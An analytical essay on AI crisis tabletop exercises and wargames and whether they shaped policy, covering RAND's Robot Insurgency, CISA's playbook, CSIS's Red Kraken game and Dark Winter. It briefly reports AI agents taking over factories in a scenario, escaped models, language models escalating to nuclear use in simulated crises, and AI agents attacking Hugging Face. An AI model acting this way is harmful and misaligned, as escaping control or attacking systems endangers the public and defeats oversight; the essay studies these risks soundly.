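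The word "simulation" made the mistake easier because it can mean a computer program that tests a drone's software, a game in which people play officials or, loosely, a story about what might happen. The same confusion can arise with AI crisis exercises. "In a simulation, AI agents took over factories" is true of Robot Insurgency, but many readers would think that software had done this in a test, when RAND's researchers had written the takeover. "In a scenario written by RAND" would be clearer and only a few words longer.

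### When the players are language models

The press has more recently covered experiments in which language models play all the roles. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses the reaction to a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played out nuclear crises against one another in 21 match-ups. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76% (20 and 16 games, if each match-up was a single game). Headlines called the models "bloodthirsty".

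Panda and Reddie consider Payne's study thoughtful and say he qualified his results more carefully than most of the headlines did. They criticise commentators for concluding that AI will inevitably create dangerous new paths to escalation if armed forces build it into their decision systems, and that it could transform wargaming by exploring strategies cheaply and automatically. They reply to both claims that games between language models provide data about language models. Such games don't show how people reason under pressure, which is what makes human wargames useful.

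They also think the models' aggression was predictable. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to calm a crisis. Payne suggests another possible cause, a common training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. Either cause would produce much the same results, so the headline figures can't show which explanation is right.

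Data about models can still matter to a government that plans to consult one in a crisis. If a general intended to use one of Payne's three models, its behaviour in his games would be a reason to test it further. She could learn much less from the results about what a president would do, or about how a different model would behave with a human checking its suggestions. A report that "AI chose nuclear war in 95% of simulations" leaves out which models played, who their opponents were and how few games there were.

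### A short reporting standard

Most of these errors would have been easier to spot if the first account of the exercise had included six facts. The table lists these facts for one finding from Robot Insurgency.

| What to report | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|
| Premises | RAND decided in advance that AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world |
| Number of runs | Four, over two months from spring 2025 |
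| Who played | 50 people: 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts |
| What varied between runs | The players, with small changes to the scenario and the options |
| What the organisers observed | Players in all four runs questioned whether the government could carry out a large shutdown, and wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest systems |
| What the authors inferred | The government may need to develop a way to do this |

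Listing the premises separately would stop anyone from presenting the spread of the agents as a finding. Stating the number of runs would have exposed the drone story immediately, because there were none. For Payne's study, the list of players would be three language models. Organisers are most likely to leave out what varied between runs, but readers need it to judge how much weight to give to matching results.

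The last two rows are the hardest to keep separate, because a good analyst moves from one to the other without noticing. The verb often helps show which row a statement belongs in. A notetaker can record that players doubted, asked, argued, refused or ran out of time. An author who writes that players "found" or "revealed" something about the outside world should check whether anyone in the room was in a position to know it. If someone was, the report can attribute the claim to that person, as in "A former Treasury official said that no such plan existed when she left in 2024." A reader can then ask the Treasury.

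An AI company could publish all six items about a private exercise in half a page, without naming anyone or including technical details that would help an attacker. A journalist with room for only one sentence could write, "In four discussions of a fictional attack, former officials and researchers doubted that Washington could shut down rogue AI without shutting down much else." That is less exciting than a story about a robot insurgency, but a member of Congress who reads it will know what to ask the agencies.

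## Which exercises have influenced policy?

When organisers say that an exercise influenced policy, they may mean that a minister attended it, or that a government did something it would not otherwise have done. Evidence that a minister attended is far from enough to show that the exercise changed what the government did.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Officials attended | A guest list, or at least the number of players and their departments |
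| They say it changed their thinking | A statement of which belief changed, ideally with a record of what they thought before |
| A document cites the exercise | The passage itself, showing what its writers took from the exercise |
| A plan or rule changed | Dated versions from before and after |
| It would not have changed otherwise | Earlier drafts, minutes or a similar agency that did not play, and a check for other causes |

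The hardest claim to establish about an exercise is that it changed a policy, because a ministry can rewrite a plan after an exercise without mentioning it, and officials can cite an exercise to support something they had already decided. Suppose a ministry's draft plan gives AI companies 72 hours to report an escaped model. Its officials play through an escape in which most of the damage happens within a day, and the next day they cut the limit to 12 hours, with a note in the margin explaining why. That would be good evidence that the exercise changed the plan, though a lawyer reviewing the draft a month later might have made the same cut.

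### A playbook that CISA tested on players

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has one of the better-documented claims to have influenced policy through an exercise. In June 2024 it ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that more than 50 experts worked through a cyberattack involving an AI system for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also sent people. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact when something goes wrong.

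The AI company Scale AI hosted a second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency used it to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with that information. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in announcing the playbook that about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises had shaped it.

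The exercises could have changed the content of CISA's playbook, but they did not cause the agency to write it. When the first exercise took place, CISA already expected to publish the playbook by the end of the year, and HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the event as supporting work on it. In *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, Cisco, a network equipment company that took part, credits the second exercise with making the playbook practical.

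That is plausible, because people who try to follow a draft during a simulated emergency soon find instructions that make no sense. But the public accounts don't identify a single passage that changed. CISA could settle the matter by publishing the draft it tested or a list of the corrections. Even then, it would be unclear how much the exercises themselves added. Easterly credited the specialists' insights and expertise, and CISA might have got much the same comments by emailing the draft to the same 150 people. The announcement also quotes executives from five companies, who all praise the playbook or the collaboration behind it but don't mention the exercises.

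### An Army programme

The US Army makes a larger claim but gives less detail. In *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), it says that an exercise with about 15 chief executives in September 2025 "launched Project ARIA", a programme for adopting AI quickly. The project has three parts: supplying AI tools to troops in the field, automating the Army's planning and budgeting, and using AI to manage supply chains.

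"Launched" could mean that the players' discussion gave the Army the idea, or that the Army used a meeting with famous executives to announce something its staff had been preparing for months. The minutes of planning meetings from that summer would show which is true. The only public claim comes from the Army's public affairs office, which has an incentive to present the day as productive.

The influence of a second exercise, in April 2026, will be easier to check. Fourteen cybersecurity executives spent half a day at the Pentagon on a scenario in which an enemy's AI attacks Army networks faster than people can respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands the Army's cyber forces, left with 19 points to consider. The Army said it intended to start trying out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. Anyone with access to Eubank's list could now count how many of the 19 points led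 to a trial.

The Army's exercises aimed to get more AI into use sooner, and several of the companies that took part sell it. Critics of AI exercises usually worry about the opposite effect, that they push governments towards alarm and restriction.

### FlowGPT in three European countries

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran a table-top exercise with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded the company that made FlowGPT, so acting against the company meant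 admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

The government had at least some influence over that company. In the second turn the organisers removed this advantage by introducing an equally capable competing model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Officials who had planned to pressure FlowGPT's maker now needed a plan that did not depend on any company's cooperation.

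The players named six priorities:

- agree in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis
- find out how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure are to AI-enabled attacks
- employ independent experts who can evaluate a model's risks
- give specific, practical information to those most at risk
- prepare international arrangements that can start quickly
- get developers to share information, using public funding and purchasing as leverage

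Shamir and colleagues don't credit the exercises with any government action. However, on 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute to evaluate advanced AI models, which closely fits the third priority. The order of events makes it much less certain that the exercise led to this decision than many people would assume if they saw the two presented side by side.

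| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Germany endorses an international statement, agreed in Seoul, that supports the creation of AI safety institutes |
| October 2025 | A group of researchers proposes a design for a German institute |
| December 2025 | RAND Europe publishes a report urging Europe to prepare for very advanced AI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos, a model adept at finding weaknesses in software, and the UK institute tests it |
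| 8 June 2026 | Germany decides to create its institute |
| Mid-June 2026 | On US government orders, Anthropic cuts foreign users off from its best models |
| 1 July 2026 | RAND publishes the report on the three exercises |
| 31 August 2026 | Germany formally announces the institute, with its first base in Berlin |

The exercise report cannot have caused the decision, because it appeared three weeks later. The German session might have taken place before the decision, though. The organisers based the exercises on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which suggests they took place in the first half of that year. Some of the players may have gone on to advise the council.

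Published accounts of the institute give other reasons for it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the promise made in Seoul and to the British example, and does not mention the exercise. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says the issue gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the German financial system. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted the institute to test models such as Mythos quickly, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Bitkom, an association of German technology companies, was also calling for an institute on the British model, although its appeal appeared in Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026) the day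 after the council had decided.

The organisers also had other ways of reaching German officials. The UK institute helped to run the exercises, and the Germans were also copying it. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026) reported in April that the institute's tests of Mythos had attracted interest abroad and that Britain planned to work with Germany and France. RAND Europe had published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which called for a preparedness plan. Afek Shamir, first author on the exercise report, was among its contributors. If RAND or the British persuaded an official, they might have done so through a report, a meeting or the game.

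The exercise might deserve little credit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a well-informed observer who knew about Seoul, Mythos and the British example would have put the chance of a German institute by the end of 2026 at 85% without any exercise. Even if the exercise had made the institute certain, it would have raised that chance by only 15 percentage points.

The later cut-off of Anthropic's models cannot explain the decision of 8 June, but it may have affected what followed. DW reported the German interior minister's view that Germany urgently had to catch up in AI. By the end of August, the government was planning a broader institute than the council's decision seemed to describe. If the exercise's players later argue for that expansion, people whose access an ally has just cut off will be arguing for it too.

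Germany's plans for emergencies raise the same difficulty. The FlowGPT players wasted time debating whether they faced a crisis, and in June the government was trying to clarify who must do what in a cyber emergency, according to Zinn (2026). But Chancellor Friedrich Merz described cyberattacks, espionage and sabotage as threats that Germany already faced, and a government facing them would want clear responsibilities even if its officials didn't know about FlowGPT.

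In the Netherlands and France, the exercises may have changed things that outsiders can't see, such as a threshold in a confidential plan. France had its own institute by August 2026, so the advice to employ independent evaluators may have been less new to French officials. A comparison with similar countries that did not host an exercise would help. If several of them also created institutes or wrote crisis thresholds in 2026, the exercises probably made little difference to those decisions.

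### Members of Congress against an AI agent

On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played a war game about Taiwan run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest and the Democrat Shri Thanedar, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). Reporters had to leave before play began so that everyone could speak freely.

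CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game in which the members played Washington and an AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets, and won a target by having three more tokens on it than its opponent. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as the software that routes cargo. The members spread their defences widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days, then added attacks on the technology firms that serve shipping companies, and finally attacked cargo software that nobody had defended.

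McCaul's remarks before and after the game may not show that he changed his mind. Before play, he said that China was three to five months behind the United States in AI. Three days after the game, *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quoted his reaction, which in the House Homeland Security Committee's full statement opens with the claim that China is "no longer months behind us". A member of his staff may have written that line, or it may be a looser version of his earlier estimate. If his estimate did change, the game gave him no good reason to change it. The committee describes the exercise as examining what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, so a smaller gap was a premise of the game.

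He had also already heard a great deal about the subject, telling the other participants before play that the committee had received extensive briefings on Mythos. The two committees' chairmen had opened an investigation into Chinese AI in April, and Anthropic had demonstrated Mythos to members in May. At a June hearing, covered in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, the chair said President Trump had signed an order that week on measuring the cyber abilities of advanced AI.

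Crane's worries also predate the game. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April roundtable, which involved no exercise, where he asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". If he had first asked that in public on 22 July, the organisers could understandably have credited their game.

After the game, CSIS recommended that Congress renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for longer than the usual short extensions. It also supported a bill to increase federal cybersecurity funding and the PILLAR Act, which would extend grants for state and local cybersecurity, and it suggested adding incentives for ports. Members of Congress played the game, but if these measures pass, the game may not be the reason. The funding bill was introduced in June, a month before the game, and Congress had already been extending the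 information-sharing law for some time. The port incentives are easier to connect with the game, in which ports were the first thing to fail.

After the game, McCaul told a reporter he wasn't sure the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of AI agents to see how an adversary might respond. This is the idea most likely to have come from playing, since he had just watched an agent do this for several rounds. He also wanted to explore including cyber weapons in military aid. If Congress later funds war games with AI opponents, and McCaul is among the sponsors, the July game will be a plausible cause. CSIS also recommends this spending and names think tanks like itself as partners for the work, so it has an interest in the funding as well as a claim to credit for it.

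### Exercises with nothing to show yet

Most organisers do not claim that their exercises changed policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's account of its April 2025 exercise in Washington describes what participants faced, but does not appear to attribute any decision to the exercise. The same seems true of the summaries of Robot Insurgency by Smith and colleagues and of the AI-generated virus scenario by Shenk and colleagues, although RAND ran the two scenarios a total of 14 times and senior officials took part. The Center for AI Policy's director called its exercise with emergency services a success, but did not point to any plan that had changed.

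CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, organised the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and Cabinet. Helping to organise an exercise goes further than attending one, and it is good evidence of official interest. But that interest came before the exercise, because the office had to agree to help run it.

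An exercise may have no reported effect on policy for several reasons. An agency may have corrected a classified plan, or a budget request may take two years to get through. Officials may have used an idea and forgotten where they heard it. The exercise may also have changed nothing. Organisers have more reason to publicise a success than to report that nothing changed, so the known cases probably make exercises look more influential than they are.

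Claims about the influence of *AI 2027* could refer to the published forecast or to the game based on it. Adler credits the game with changing how he thinks, but he isn't an official. A senator who warns about superhuman AI by the end of 2027 has probably come across the forecast or a news story about it, and a mention of the title in a hearing would not show that anyone had played the game. Better evidence of the game's influence would be an official citing a lesson that isn't in the forecast, such as wanting an emergency line to Beijing because her team had no way to reach the Chinese players. Organisers could also ask which players had read the forecast beforehand, and compare changes in their views with changes in the views of readers who never played.

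### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

People have disputed earlier claims that an exercise influenced policy. In the Dark Winter exercise, on 22 and 23 June 2001, current and former senior officials acted out three meetings of the US National Security Council during a fictional smallpox attack. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* explains that the organisers built the players' decisions into the later stages of the story. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people, and the fictional government quickly ran short.

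Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, later presented Dark Winter as a triumph. Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, said that the exercise was meant to shock influential people and had "succeeded magnificently". Sam Nunn, the former senator who had played the president, testified to Congress about the danger a month after the exercise. After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing. According to the magazine, the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and the stockpile eventually reached 300 million doses. O'Toole had recently joined the university, which gave the magazine a reason to praise her work.

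On this evidence, officials attended, one of them testified, and the vice president asked to hear more. But the government might have bought the vaccine anyway, because smallpox was already on its agenda. *Smallpox Research Activities* (LeDuc, Damon and colleagues, 2002) describes a federal research programme that followed from a 1999 report and was under way before the exercise. Cheney asked for his briefing only after the September 11 attacks, and even Pitt Med says that most people who heard about Dark Winter that summer were not very alarmed. Letters containing anthrax soon made a biological attack seem even closer. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* links President Bush's later order to vaccinate troops and health workers to the fear that followed those letters, and does not mention the exercise at that point.

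Dark Winter may still have had a narrower influence, by helping to direct the demand for action that the 11 September attacks created. Officials had many possible terrorist threats to choose from, and the exercise gave Cheney a detailed scenario for one of them, with vaccine as an obvious purchase. A historian could test this explanation by comparing the vaccine orders that the government had placed or planned by June 2001 with those it placed that autumn.

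An exercise can also influence a policy that does not succeed. The vaccination campaign reached about 500,000 military personnel and 40,000 health workers before it stopped because of side effects. The Center for Health Security now warns on its *Dark Winter* page that the figures used to model the outbreak were fictional.

### Too many causes in 2026

It is even harder to attribute a policy change to an AI exercise held in 2026, because other events that year may also explain it. Mythos appeared in April, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September. The officials who attend exercises heard about each of these events, sometimes within days of a session.

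Between 30 April and 15 July, before the July attack became public, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that more than half thought the risk of losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe had reached or passed the level they considered acceptable. Because many such people were already worried, an organiser who found similar officials alarmed in August would have learned little about the exercise's effect. If the institute repeats the survey, it could ask respondents whether they have taken part in an exercise since, which would at least allow a comparison between players and non-players who had read the same news.

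When politicians explained in September why they wanted to act, they cited statements by AI company leaders. Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* quotes Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who called the industry leaders' comments a "bright flashing red light", and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, who cited the chief executives' admission that development should slow down. They may also have had reasons they didn't mention, since a chief executive's warning makes a better public argument than a think tank's exercise.

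Companies also lobby, and exercises can be part of the lobbying. According to the Axios story on Ya Libnan, the AI executives who hope to shape the laws that follow a catastrophe think regulation has no chance of passing for now. OpenAI took part in CISA's first exercise and the Army's second. A participating company can explain its technology, which officials need, and can also suggest which solutions are realistic. If a rule later follows the company's advice, crediting the exercise would require knowing whether officials learned from the game itself, from the company during the game, or from its lobbyists beforehand.

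By the middle of September, Washington had made almost no substantive response to the incidents, a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists or the companies' own appeals, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried more about losing to China. If an actual attack by AI agents could not get a bill through Congress, a fictional attack's failure to do so is little evidence of how well the organisers designed the exercise.

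Exercises are more likely to influence decisions that one office can make by itself, such as whom to call, when to declare an emergency or what goes into a playbook. To avoid crediting an exercise with changes it had already planned, an agency could list those changes, with dates, and give the list to someone outside the team before the exercise began. A year later, it could review the changes it had made, cross off those on the list, and check whether news events had prompted the rest.
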